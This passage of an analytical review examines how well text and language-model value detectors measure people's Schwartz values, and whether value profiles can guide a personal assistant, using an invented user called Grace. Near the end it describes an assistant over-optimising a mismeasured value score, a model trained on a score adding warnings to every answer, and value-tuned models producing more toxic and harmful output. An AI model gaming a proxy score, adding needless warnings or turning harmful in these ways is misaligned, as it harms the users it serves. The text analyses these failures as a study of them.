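| Hedonism | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Achievement | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Power | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

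These correlations can be converted into the probability that the text score correctly picks which of two random people values something more. If both scores follow a bell curve, the probability is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The text score would be right 60% of the time for tradition in the essays (the best result in the table), 54% for universalism on Facebook, and 51% for security on Facebook.

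The essays were the shortest texts but produced the highest average, probably because the instructions asked people to describe their values. The Facebook users wrote about sixteen times as much, but they weren't responding to those instructions. The picture stories, in which students invented characters and plots, revealed almost nothing about the students' own answers.

The student samples are small, so any single correlation in the last three columns could easily be off by 0.15. In the two larger samples, the 95% intervals for the security correlation run from about −0.08 to 0.08 for the essays and from −0.05 to 0.09 for Facebook, so any real relationship between the dictionary's security score and the questionnaire must be very weak.

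The security words do capture the subject, since their frequency correlated at 0.32 with the "risk" category of the LIWC dictionary, which also covers danger and safety. The score seems to measure how much people write about danger and safety, but not how much they say they value security. In both larger samples, people who used more security words tended to rate self-direction slightly higher (correlations of 0.11 and 0.14).

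A shortage of security words explains only part of the result. The students' life stories averaged one security word among thirty value words, so a single extra word could move someone far up the ranking. The seven memories contained about four security words per student, but the correlation was still −0.02.

Some older studies report stronger predictions. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Chen and colleagues combined many LIWC categories and explained between 13.8% and 18.2% of the variance in the values of 799 Reddit users, although no single category correlated above 0.18 with any value. Such totals can be partly due to chance. If researchers test a prediction on the same people whose data they used to build it, 60 categories unrelated to values would be expected to explain about 7.5% of the variance among 799 people.

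### Recovering a whole profile

The dictionary seems to do better when researchers compare a person's ten text scores with their ten questionnaire scores. The average correlation between the two profiles was 0.41 for the essays and 0.33 for Facebook.

However, most people rate benevolence high and power low, so a method that ignored the texts and gave everyone the average profile would also do fairly well. Ponizovskiy and colleagues therefore removed the average profile and compared only how each person differed from it. The correlation fell to 0.20 for the essays and 0.10 for Facebook.

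In an earlier study used for comparison, people who knew a respondent well filled in the questionnaire on that person's behalf. Their answers correlated with the respondent's own at 0.80 overall, and at 0.66 after removing the average profile. Someone close to the respondent therefore knows far more about the respondent's values than the dictionary could extract from their posts.

### Using a language model instead of a word list

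A word list can't tell whose values a word refers to. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, discuss a text in which "friendly" and "goal" describe the writer's deskmate, but the dictionary counts both words towards the writer's own score. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, tries to avoid this in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo turns the text into short statements about what the author feels or believes.
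2. ValueLlama, the model that also labelled the Russian messages, judges whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it. The statement's score is the probability of "supports" minus the probability of "opposes".
3. The author's score for a value is the average over all the relevant statements.

The method accounts for direction and tries to leave out other people's values. But it ignores how often a person expresses a value, so someone who praises safety once can get the same security score as someone who praises it in every post.

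Ye and colleagues applied the method to 791 blogs but had no questionnaire answers from the bloggers. They compared the method's scores with those of the Personal Values Dictionary. The correlation was 0.09 for security, between 0.00 and 0.14 for the other values, and 0.07 on average. They consider these correlations weak but in line with theory, and so take them as support for the method. A more cautious reading is that the two tools produced nearly unrelated scores for the same text. The dictionary measures how often a value comes up and the method measures how favourably, so the comparison can't show which is closer to the bloggers' values.

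They also report that 86.6% of the statements pointed in the same direction as the blogger's overall score, and they take this as evidence of stable personal values. But most statements about a given value point the same way whoever writes them. About 90% of the statements relevant to self-direction support it, while 73% of those relevant to conformity oppose it. Assigning every blogger the usual direction for each value would match 84.5% of the statements. Using each blogger's own score instead adds only about two percentage points, and part of that gain arises because each statement counts toward the score it is compared with.

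None of these results shows how well a current language model would predict a writer's questionnaire answers. The correlations with questionnaires were calculated from word counts, and the test with a language model did not include questionnaires.

### How detection errors change a writer's score

Some of the weak agreement could come from errors in detecting values, which any value model makes. Let *p* be the share of a writer's sentences that express a value, *r* the model's recall, and *f* its false-positive rate, meaning the share of the remaining sentences that it wrongly marks. The share of sentences that the model marks is then

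*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to two invented writers, with a recall of 0.4 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. These are close to the rough estimates for the winning ValueEval'24 run on personal security (0.42 and 0.014).

| Per 1,000 sentences | Ella | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Express security | 50 | 10 |
| Correctly marked | 20 | 4 |
| Wrongly marked | 19 | 19.8 |
| Marked in total | 39 | 23.8 |

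Ella expresses security five times as often as Farid, but the model marks 3.9% of her sentences and 2.4% of his, which is only about 1.6 times as many. More than four-fifths of the sentences it marks for Farid are false alarms.

Collecting more of their writing wouldn't solve this, because the model makes the same kinds of error in new sentences as in old ones. With 100 of Ella's sentences, her observed rate would typically differ from 3.9% by about two percentage points by chance. With 10,000 sentences, it would differ by only 0.2 points, or somewhat more if many of them are about the same events. The observed rate would therefore settle at 3.9% rather than the true 5%.

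The formula can be rewritten as *q* = *f* + (*r* − *f*)*p*, which is linear in *p*. If *r* is greater than *f* and both are the same for everyone, a writer who expresses security more often still gets a higher score. Such errors therefore can't explain a correlation near zero when there is plenty of text. Either the error rates differ from writer to writer, or people don't write most about the values they hold.

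The ranking of values within one person's profile is less reliable, because models detect some values better than others. Suppose that 4% of Ella's sentences express achievement, and that the model detects this value with a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.03. It would label 5.3% of her sentences as achievement and 3.9% as security, even though she writes more about security.

### Correcting the observed rate

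If researchers know a model's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For Ella, this gives (0.039 − 0.02)/0.38 = 0.05, the correct answer. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction removes the bias but magnifies random error, here by a factor of 1/0.38, or about 2.6. If Farid has written 1,000 sentences, his corrected rate will typically be off by 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the true rate of 1%. The corrected rate will be negative about one time in five.

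It also assumes that *r* and *f* are the same for every writer. The next table shows the results of using *r* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.02 for three people to whom those figures don't apply.

| Writer | True rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names fears directly | 5% | 0.6 | 0.02 | 4.9% | 7.6% |
| Only hints at them | 5% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.9% | 2.4% |
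| Nurse who writes about her shifts | 1% | 0.4 | 0.05 | 5.4% | 8.8% |

The first two writers express security equally often, but after the correction one seems to express it three times as often as the other. The nurse has the lowest true rate but the highest corrected rate, because the model mistakes many of her reports about patients for concern about her own health or her family's.

Such differences are likely in practice because people connect the same value with different actions, as Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) note in *ValuesML*, the paper on the news and manifesto corpus. Protecting the environment, for instance, may mean saving water to people in Brazil and recycling to people in Britain. A model that has learned to recognise only one of these may have lower recall for writers who mention the other.

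A researcher could estimate the error rates separately for each writer by labelling some of that writer's sentences by hand. If a value appears in 5% of sentences, the researcher would need to label about 1,000 of them to find 50 examples for estimating recall. Few people have written enough for this to be less work than labelling everything they wrote.

### How centring spreads an error

Centring subtracts a person's own average from each score, so an error in one value's score affects all the others. If a writer expresses security in 10% of her sentences and each of the other nine values in 4%, her average rate is 4.6%. If a model detects the other nine perfectly but misses security altogether, the average falls to 3.6%.

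| | Security | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 4% |
| True centred score | +5.4 | −0.6 |
| Observed rate | 0% | 4% |
| Observed centred score | −3.6 | +0.4 |

The nine other values move from below her average to above it, even though the model scored them correctly. Each rises by a tenth of the amount the model misses, or by a nineteenth if there are nineteen values instead of ten.

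The error also affects comparisons between people. A second writer might express each of the ten values in 4% of his sentences. His true centred score for hedonism would then be 0, compared with −0.6 for the first writer. If the model misses security for both writers, both get +0.4 for hedonism and the difference disappears. Someone looking only at the hedonism scores would have no reason to suspect that the model had missed security.

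Researchers can guard against this by also reporting the uncentred rates. They can also leave out a poorly detected value before centring, but the scores then describe priorities only among the remaining values.

### Why people write about some values more than others

Even error-free labels would reflect other things besides the writer's priorities, including the topic. Fischer and colleagues asked students to describe a positive experience and a great challenge. Among the ten values, achievement ranked second in the words of these stories but fifth in the students' questionnaire ratings. A story about a challenge usually explains how the writer overcame it, so the assignment led students to use achievement words whatever they valued.

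What people write also depends on who will read it. They may avoid appearing hungry for power and prefer to appear kind. On Facebook, benevolence words correlated more strongly with self-reported tradition (0.17) and conformity (0.15) than with self-reported benevolence (0.07). Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that writing about kindness can be a sign of conformity, because others approve of it. Removing the average profile lowered agreement by almost the same amount on Facebook (0.23) as in the essays (0.21), so the slightly larger drop on Facebook, which the researchers cite as further support, adds little to the argument.

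A writer's role can also affect which values a text expresses. Parties write manifestos to win votes, and the values they choose to mention can depend on how they want to present a policy. According to Scharfbillig and colleagues, the same policy can be presented as a way of ensuring freedom and democracy or as a threat to safety. The language of a manifesto can also differ from what the party's supporters value. In the United States, Republican manifestos contained more self-direction words than Democratic ones, although surveys more often associate self-direction with the left. Ponizovskiy and colleagues attribute this to the Republican Party's long-standing commitment to individual freedom, which makes "liberty" part of the tradition it wants to preserve.

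Finally, people may rarely mention a value they take for granted. In the life-story study, the students rated security as exactly average in importance, yet security words made up only 3% of the value words in their stories. This fits the idea that people write about safety mainly when something threatens it. Part of the gap arises because the dictionary has fewer words for security than for any other value, but those words still make up 8% of the list.

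### Is the questionnaire the right standard?

A weak correlation with a questionnaire counts against a text measure only if the questionnaire is a good measure of values. People may describe themselves as they would like to be, and some agree with almost every item. For these reasons, and because writing is actual behaviour, Fischer and colleagues doubt that researchers should judge text scores by self-reports. They acknowledge that online behaviour has its own distortions.

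Errors in the questionnaires are too small to explain the results for security. In both studies of students' own experiences, the security items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.75. At that reliability, random error would reduce a true correlation of 0.50 to about 0.43, not to zero. The high agreement between respondents and people close to them also suggests that the questionnaires measure something real, though both may hold some of the same flattering beliefs about the respondent.

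A better argument for text is that it might predict behaviour that questionnaires don't. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues tested this in *Values in Words* (2015), using essays that Ponizovskiy and colleagues later reused. Each person wrote one essay about their values and another about everything they had done in the past week. The researchers used a program to group words that tended to occur together, which produced 16 themes from the values essays, such as religion and honesty, and 27 from the behaviour essays, such as chores and family care. Themes from the values essays shared at least 1% of their variance (a correlation of about 0.1 or more) with 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while Schwartz questionnaire scores did so with only 6.

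The result supports text less strongly than it appears to. Both essays came from the same people in the same survey, so a person who likes to write about family will use family words in both, whatever they did that week. The essays also provided 16 possible predictors, compared with the questionnaire's ten. The behaviour was self-reported, and reliance on self-report is one of the objections to questionnaires.

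Boyd and colleagues found the same pattern in the posts of 130,828 Facebook users, 1,260 of whom had completed the questionnaire. This time they removed words that belonged to both a value theme and a behaviour theme, but they still counted both kinds of theme in the same posts. Someone who posts about going to church may use, in the same sentence, "faith", which counts as a value, and "worship", which counts as behaviour. The finding shows that some subjects appear together in people's posts, but it is weak evidence that text reveals what people do.

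A fairer test would use recorded behaviour, such as donations or attendance at events. Researchers would collect texts and questionnaire answers beforehand, then check whether the two together predict the behaviour better than the questionnaire alone. If they do, the text scores measure something useful about people even where they differ from self-reports.

### Averages for groups

Ponizovskiy and colleagues argue that small correlations are still useful for comparing groups, because individual differences average out. If two groups differ by half a standard deviation in how much they value universalism, and a text score correlates with the questionnaire at 0.14, as on Facebook, the expected difference between the groups' text scores is 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07 standard deviations. With 10,000 people in each group, this is about five times the standard error, so researchers would almost certainly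 detect it. But if they picked one person from each group, the text scores would put the two in the expected order only 52% of the time.

The averaging removes random differences between people, but not differences in what the groups write about. Since the effect of values is only 0.07 standard deviations, a slight difference in topics could cancel or reverse it. This may have happened with gender. Women used more benevolence words and fewer power words than men, as surveys would predict. But they used fewer universalism words in all three collections that recorded gender, with correlations of about −0.1, although surveys find that women value universalism more. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suspect that discussions of broad social issues are less welcoming to women. If they are right, the universalism scores partly measure who takes part in such discussions.

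Group averages are safest when the claim is about what a group expresses. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein and colleagues used trained models to label more than six million Reddit posts from about 12,000 communities with Schwartz's values. One finding was a very negative attitude to conformity in communities for vegans and for opponents of the monarchy. This finding describes the posts in those communities, and other researchers can check it by having people label a sample of the posts. It doesn't show that a particular vegan dislikes conformity in other parts of life. Nor does it describe the average member, because frequent posters contribute more and members who only read contribute nothing.

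## Whether a learned value model can stand in for a person

Some researchers want to use value scores to make a language model act as a particular person would. Suppose that Grace, an invented user, lets an assistant answer requests from her family, and her brother asks to borrow half her savings. An assistant that knew how much Grace values security and benevolence might be able to answer for her. It could learn this from her messages if four premises hold:

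1. Value labels capture the values that a text expresses.
2. The value model recovers every dimension about equally well.
3. The values a person expresses, added up over many texts, track her priorities.
4. Her priorities determine what she would want in a given case.

The first three are at best partly true. Readers often disagree about labels, models detect some values far better than others, and what individuals write is only weakly related to their priorities. Grace could avoid these problems by filling in a questionnaire, but the assistant would still have to derive a decision about the loan from her priorities.

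### From priorities to a decision

Values predict some attitudes, such as those towards immigration. But this is a correlation across many people, and any one person can differ from it a lot. Grace's answer also depends on more than her value priorities.

Her answer depends on what she believes about her brother. If he has repaid every earlier loan, lending to him puts her savings at little risk, but someone with the same priorities who didn't trust him would answer differently. Her answer also depends on what security means to her, because the loan puts her savings at risk but may protect a family she can rely on. She may also have promised their mother to look after him, which a general score doesn't record.

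Value scores also don't show how much of one value a person would give up for another. A questionnaire might give Grace centred scores of +0.8 for benevolence and +0.5 for security. Benevolence ranks higher, but the scores don't indicate how much of her savings she would risk to help someone.

A defender of value models could reply that the fourth premise is stronger than necessary. A person's priorities needn't determine every choice if they improve the assistant's guesses, and a language model can take the facts from the conversation. This reply is reasonable and can be tested. If it is right, a model given a person's value scores should predict her choices better than one without them.

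### Training a model on a value profile

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, trained language models to answer like people with a given value profile. They took the questionnaire answers of 54,763 people in 28 countries from the European Social Survey and sorted the people into 100 clusters with similar scores. They averaged the scores within each cluster and each country to get 128 target profiles, each with ten scores from 1 to 6. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small model released by Meta, for each profile.

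The training texts were arguments from Touché23-ValueEval, which Kang and colleagues used in two ways:

- **Argument generation.** The model learns which arguments a person would make. For each argument, the procedure looks up the person's scores for all the values it expresses and takes the lowest. If this score reaches a threshold, the model learns to present the argument with "I would say", and otherwise with "I would not say". With a threshold of 4, someone who scores 5 on security and 2 on universalism wouldn't make an argument that expresses both.
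- **Question answering.** The model learns to say how much an argument is like the person, on the questionnaire's six-point scale. The correct answer is the person's score for the value that the argument expresses. A score of 5.2 becomes a 5 in 80% of cases and a 6 in the other 20%.

Both tasks confuse expression with endorsement, so a model could learn that people who value security would argue both for and against strict policing.

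Kang and colleagues then gave the models the values questionnaire. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the models' scores and the target scores, with both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B with the profile and value definitions in the prompt | 0.189 |
| ChatGPT with the same information | 0.146 |
| LLaMA 7B trained on argument generation | 0.182 |
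| LLaMA 7B trained on question answering | 0.053 |
| LLaMA 7B trained on both | 0.034 |

An error of 0.034 corresponds to about 0.9 points on the six-point scale. Most of the improvement came from question answering, which closely resembles the questionnaire, so the test partly measures recall of the scores the model was given. The average can also hide a poorly learned value, since an error of 0.34 on security and none on the other nine values would give the same 0.034.

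Two further tests concern the step from priorities to decisions. In one, the models had to agree or disagree with everyday behaviour described in ValueNet, and their error was 0.071. But the correct answers came from the groups' value profiles, not from records of what their members did, so the test assumes that behaviour follows from values.

The other test used real survey answers on political, religious and other issues. The trained models had a squared error of 0.099, compared with 0.137 to 0.221 for the prompted ones. This is better evidence that value scores help to predict opinions, but an error of 0.099 still amounts to about three points on a scale from 0 to 10. A model that always gives the middle answer would be a useful comparison. Group averages are rarely near the ends of a scale, and if they were typically two points from the middle, that model's squared error would be only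 about 0.04. The targets were also groups, and a person can differ from their group's average on any issue.

### Rewarding answers that match a target

A value model can also score what a language model writes. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2024) collected about 20,000 answers from language models, many of them to questions designed to provoke harmful replies. Each answer has a score for each of the ten values: +1 if it supports the value, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if there is no clear connection. GPT-4 judged every answer with five different prompts, and the majority judgement became the score. Three people with training in psychology corrected the cases where the five judgements differed most.

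In one example, a user asks how much hitmen cost. An answer that warns against hiring one gets +1 for security, conformity and benevolence. An answer that lists prices gets −1 for security and conformity but +1 for achievement, presumably because it does what the user asked.

Yao and colleagues trained a DeBERTa model to predict the ten numbers. They then used its predictions to train Alpaca 7B, a small language model, with the reward

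reward = −distance(predicted values of the answer, target values)

The closer an answer comes to the target, the higher its reward. Researchers can change the target without retraining the value model.

The value model was right in 87.0% of cases overall, but its accuracy varied considerably:

| Value | Accuracy | Value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 98.1% | Achievement | 84.6% |
| Stimulation | 95.9% | Self-direction | 82.8% |
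| Hedonism | 95.8% | Conformity | 80.4% |
| Power | 92.4% | Security | 77.5% |
| Universalism | 91.2% | Benevolence | 71.1% |

The high figures are less impressive than they look because the harmful questions had little to do with stimulation or hedonism, so a model that always predicted 0 for these values would usually be right. Always predicting 0 would work less well for security and benevolence, which come up often in the answers.

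Yao and colleagues tried five targets. Two focused on a single value, and three were the average questionnaire scores of a country.

| Target | Distance before training | Distance after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1.001 | 0.512 | 49% |
| Benevolence | 0.832 | 0.794 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 3.298 | 2.243 | 32% |
| France | 3.384 | 2.519 | 26% |
| Netherlands | 3.169 | 2.408 | 24% |

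Training halved the distance to the security target but barely changed the distance to the benevolence target. One reason may be the value model's low accuracy on benevolence. Another may be that questions about crime give a model more opportunities to mention safety than caring for someone close. The distances probably make the method look better than it is, because Yao and colleagues measured the models' values with the same value model that supplied the rewards. But when the target was chosen for safety, independent judges (humans and GPT-4) found the trained model less harmful than one trained in the standard way on the same answers.

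A more basic problem is that the country targets use how important people consider a value to set how strongly every answer should support it. The British average for security is 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, so every answer would have to support security to that degree, even an answer about how to boil an egg. The three countries' averages also differ by less than 0.8 points on every value on the original six-point scale, which is less than the typical error of Kang and colleagues' trained models.

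Yao and colleagues suggest that individual users could set their own targets by completing a questionnaire, but they didn't test this.

### Scoring how strongly an answer expresses a value

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) wanted to control the strength of a value as well as its direction. They first found that language models are poor at rating strength directly. For 48% of texts, different models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed a value. When the models ranked texts instead, the disagreement fell to 29%.

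Kim and colleagues therefore built their scale from comparisons. For each value, they collected up to 10,000 texts, using ValueNet and the Touché arguments for Schwartz's values, and had several models choose which of two texts supported the value more. If the two texts have strengths θ₁ and θ₂, the probability of choosing the first is

*P* = exp(θ₁) / (exp(θ₁) + exp(θ₂))

If two texts differ in strength by 1, a model should choose the stronger one 73% of the time. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the choices and rescales them to run from −10 to 10. To score a new answer, another model ranks it three times, each time among five texts with known scores.

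The scores agree fairly well with people's ratings, differing by 1.4 points on average. However, a score of 5 may not represent the same strength for security as for benevolence, because each value has its own scale that depends on the most extreme text in its collection. One unusually extreme text about security would push all the other security scores towards zero.

Kim and colleagues used this scale to test ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts told a model that it was a person who strongly or slightly valued or rejected something, and then asked one of 500 questions. The values responded differently:

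- Conformity hardly moved in either direction.
- Hedonism rose when the prompt asked for more of it but resisted attempts to lower it.
- Security mostly moved down, probably because the models' ordinary answers already supported it strongly.

When a prompt gave targets for five values at once, the value with the strongest positive target dominated the answer. Negative targets usually weakened a value without reversing it. An assistant given Grace's whole profile this way might therefore act mainly on her highest value, although trade-offs like the loan also depend on her other values.

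Kim and colleagues also tested whether profiles help predict opinions. They used 5% of the data for 22 American demographic groups to build a profile of each group, then had models predict each group's most common answer to survey questions.

| Model | Group's name only | Profile of Schwartz values | Profile of moral duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 56.5% | 58.6% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 53.2% | 57.8% | 56.3% |
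| GLM-4 32B | 57.5% | 58.2% | 59.4% |

The Schwartz profiles raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, but profiles based on duties such as justice and gratitude did better than these with two of the three models. Values therefore seem to help a little, but Schwartz's list has no clear advantage. Even a model with a perfect score on this test would misjudge many individuals, because if 55% of a group choose the most common answer, predicting it for every member is wrong for the other 45%.

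### How uneven scores change a person's weights

Suppose that the assistant does know Grace's priorities, and that they can be written as weights of 0.4 for security and 0.6 for benevolence. It compares plans by how much they would change each value:

true score = 0.4 × change in security + 0.6 × change in benevolence

The assistant can't observe these changes directly, so it relies on a value model to score a description of each plan. Suppose that the model's security score responds to real changes at 0.3 of their full strength and its benevolence score at 0.9. The assistant then calculates

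0.4 × 0.3 × change in security + 0.6 × 0.9 × change in benevolence

which gives 0.12 for each unit of security and 0.54 for each unit of benevolence. As shares of their total, 0.66, the effective weights are 18% and 82%.

This can reverse a decision. One plan raises security by 2 units, and another raises benevolence by 1. Grace's own weights give the first plan a score of 0.8 and the second 0.6, so the first is better. The assistant scores them 0.24 and 0.54, so it wrongly chooses the second. By Grace's weights, 1.5 units of security make up for one unit of benevolence, but by the assistant's weights it takes 4.5.

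Missed sentences and false alarms can both weaken a score's response. In the earlier formula for estimated rates, the response is recall minus the false-positive rate, so a recall of 0.32 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 would give 0.3. If the score is too high by the same amount for every plan, the error does no harm because the differences between plans stay the same. A weak response also doesn't matter if it is equally weak for both values.

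An assistant that writes to match target scores can make the opposite error and put too much emphasis on security, the value its model detects poorly. Suppose the model measures security at 0.3 times its real level and benevolence at 0.9 times, and the assistant aims for answers with a measured security of 0.4 and a measured benevolence of 0.6. The real levels must then be 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for security and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for benevolence.

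The responses of 0.3 and 0.9 are invented. Security isn't always the weaker of the two. In the news and manifesto sentences, models detect societal security better than caring, and in Yao and colleagues' data, benevolence has the lowest accuracy of the ten values. Researchers would have to measure the real responses on the kind of text the assistant scores.

### When stronger optimisation makes the error worse

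An assistant optimises more strongly if it considers more plans or trains for longer against the same score. Stronger optimisation makes the error worse when each further gain in a well-measured value does more harm to a poorly measured one.

Suppose that Grace's assistant decides how much money to give to relatives who ask for help. Giving an amount *x* raises benevolence by *x* and lowers security by *x*², because the first gifts come from spare money and later ones from the money for her rent. With the same weights and responses as before,

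true score = 0.6*x* − 0.4*x*²

measured score = 0.54*x* − 0.12*x*²

| Amount given | Loss of security | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 1.50 | 2.25 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| 2.25 | 5.06 | 0.61 | −0.68 |

The true score is highest for a gift of 0.75, but the measured score is highest at 2.25. An assistant that considers only gifts up to 0.75 therefore makes the best choice for Grace. If it considers every amount, it gives 2.25, which raises the measured score further but leaves her worse off than if it had given nothing.

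Training a model hard to raise a value score can also improve the score without changing anything that matters to the user. In Yao and colleagues' comparison of models, GPT-4 scored lower on security and benevolence than LLaMA 2 7B. They attribute this mainly to GPT-4 simply refusing harmful requests, whereas LLaMA 2 added warnings and suggested legal alternatives. Such advice can be useful, but a model trained hard on this score might add a warning to every answer, even when it made no one safer.

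### Harms from models tuned to particular values

Tuning a model to a person's values may also change how it handles harmful requests. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, used Kang and colleagues' method to tune Llama 2 7B to 154 value profiles. Fourteen were extreme, with a score of 6 for one value or one higher-order value and 1 for everything else. The other 140 came from survey respondents, chosen because their profiles were close to the extreme ones.

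Choi and colleagues had the models continue each toxic prompt ten times and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. They also measured how often the models wrote negatively about demographic groups.

| Model | Toxic continuation | Negative about a group |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 7B | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Tuned on general instructions (Alpaca) | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| Tuned on summaries of dialogues | 17.6% | 22.4% |
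| Value profile in the prompt, no tuning | 17.7% | 16.3% |
| Tuned to value profiles, average of 154 models | 30.9% | 18.5% |

The toxicity didn't come directly from the training texts, since only five of more than 8,000 arguments had a toxicity score above 50%. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models became more harmful because their text reflected the values they were tuned on. But putting the profiles in a prompt hardly changed toxicity, so the increase may have more to do with training on arguments than with the values. Tuning a model on the same arguments with a neutral profile would help separate the two causes.

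Differences among the 154 models are more informative about particular values. Choi and colleagues gave the models harmful requests in 25 categories from two collections, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and used regression to estimate how harm in each category varied with each value.

| Value | More harm with a higher score | Less harm with a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | – |
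| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | – |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | – |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | – |
| Achievement | – | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Security | – | Tailored financial advice |

Choi and colleagues explain many of these links with psychological research. For example, studies of people have found that hedonism is associated with delinquency, and a strong concern for security with less white-collar crime. Other links seem to come from the training texts. Arguments labelled with power are often about the need to prevent violence, which could explain why models tuned to power were less likely to help with violence. Choi and colleagues have no firm explanation for the link between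 universalism and deception. Ten values and 25 categories give 250 possible links, of which about 12 would pass a 5% test by chance, so some of the twenty or so links in the table may be accidental.

They also tested the links by telling models to disregard the relevant value. On requests involving deception, models tuned to universalism had an average harm score of 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 5. Telling them to disregard universalism lowered the score to 2.69, and a general instruction to be safe lowered it to 2.91. This suggests that the value contributed to the harm, but telling the models to disregard an unrelated value might also have made them more cautious. The effect was weaker in some newer models without value tuning. For sexual content, telling Gemma 2 9B to disregard self-direction lowered its score only from 4.22 to 4.15, while the safety instruction lowered it to 2.94.

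If the link for security is real, an assistant that underestimates how much Grace values security could misjudge the loan and might also be more willing to give her risky financial advice.

### Reporting uncertainty and asking the person

Some scores may be less reliable than others, so an assistant could keep a range of plausible scores for each value and act only when the same plan is best throughout those ranges.

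Suppose one plan adds 2 units of security and another adds 1 unit of benevolence. If *w* is Grace's weight for security and 1 − *w* is her weight for benevolence, the security plan is better when 2*w* > 1 − *w*, which means *w* is above 1/3. If the assistant knows only that *w* is between 0.2 and 0.6, it can't tell which plan is better. If the security plan added 5 units instead, it would be better whenever *w* was above 1/6. That covers the whole range from 0.2 to 0.6, so the assistant could choose the security plan without knowing *w* more precisely.

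The range has to include the value model's systematic errors, which more messages from Grace wouldn't reduce. People would have to label some texts for each value separately to measure these errors.

When the range is too wide, the assistant can ask Grace. Six items of the revised questionnaire cover both kinds of security, although centring her scores would require her to answer the rest. But the items on personal security are among the least reliable, and her answers would still describe only her general priorities. The assistant could instead ask about the case itself, for example whether she would lend her brother money she might need for rent. This avoids the uncertain step of inferring her decision from her priorities. However, an assistant that asks about every difficult case saves her little work, unless it can learn from her answers how to handle similar ones.

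### Dropping the fixed dimensions

An assistant could also learn from such answers directly, without first converting them into ten or nineteen scores. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, using the World Values Survey. They turned about 93,000 people's answers to 253 questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model read up to 200 statements from one person and then predicted that person's answers to 39 other questions.

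The table gives accuracy for 800 people. The coarse version of the test groups answers into broad positions, such as satisfied or dissatisfied, while the detailed version keeps finer degrees.

| Method | Coarse answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o with no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o with demographic information only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
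| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Majority answer of the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on other people's answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Given 200 of a person's answers, GPT-4o predicted their other answers less accurately than a method that predicts the most common answer for everyone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better. The trained model was much more accurate than GPT-4o, but only about one percentage point more accurate than a simple method that finds people with similar answers and predicts their majority answer. Personal information clearly helps, since both of these methods beat the most common answer by about nine points or more. A language model adds little accuracy when many other people have answered the same question.

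Nobody else has answered the question about Grace's brother, so the similarity method can't handle it. The test doesn't show whether the trained model could, because the model had been trained on other people's answers to every question in the test, even though the people tested were new to it.

Accuracy is still uneven without the dimensions. One version of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were both right 63.7% of the time, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied more between demographic groups, with an average standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points compared with 1.9. Models also predicted answers about happiness and ethical norms better than answers about economic values. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare their approach with value profiles, so the results don't show that it is better. Researchers could test this by giving one model a person's Schwartz scores and another a selection of the person's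 answers, then having both predict the same choices.

A free-text profile is a middle option between a list of scores and a record of past answers. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues had language models summarise a person's values in ordinary language, based on examples of that person's ratings. Another model then used the description to predict further ratings. The descriptions kept at least 70% of the useful information in the examples, and contained more useful information than demographic data. The 70% is a share of the information in the examples, not the share of predictions that were correct. If the examples themselves improved predictions only slightly, a description that kept 70% of their information would improve them even less.

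Grace's profile might read, "Helps her family whenever she can, but never touches the money for her rent." Unlike a pair of weights, this sentence includes a condition that applies directly to the loan. It may not settle every conflict, and Sorensen and colleagues leave open how well models handle conflicting values in a profile. They also haven't yet asked people how well the descriptions represent them. If a model fails to detect Grace's concern for security, it will leave the rent out of her profile, just as a value model would score her too low on security. But she could read the profile, notice the omission and correct it, which would be much harder with a security score of 0.4.
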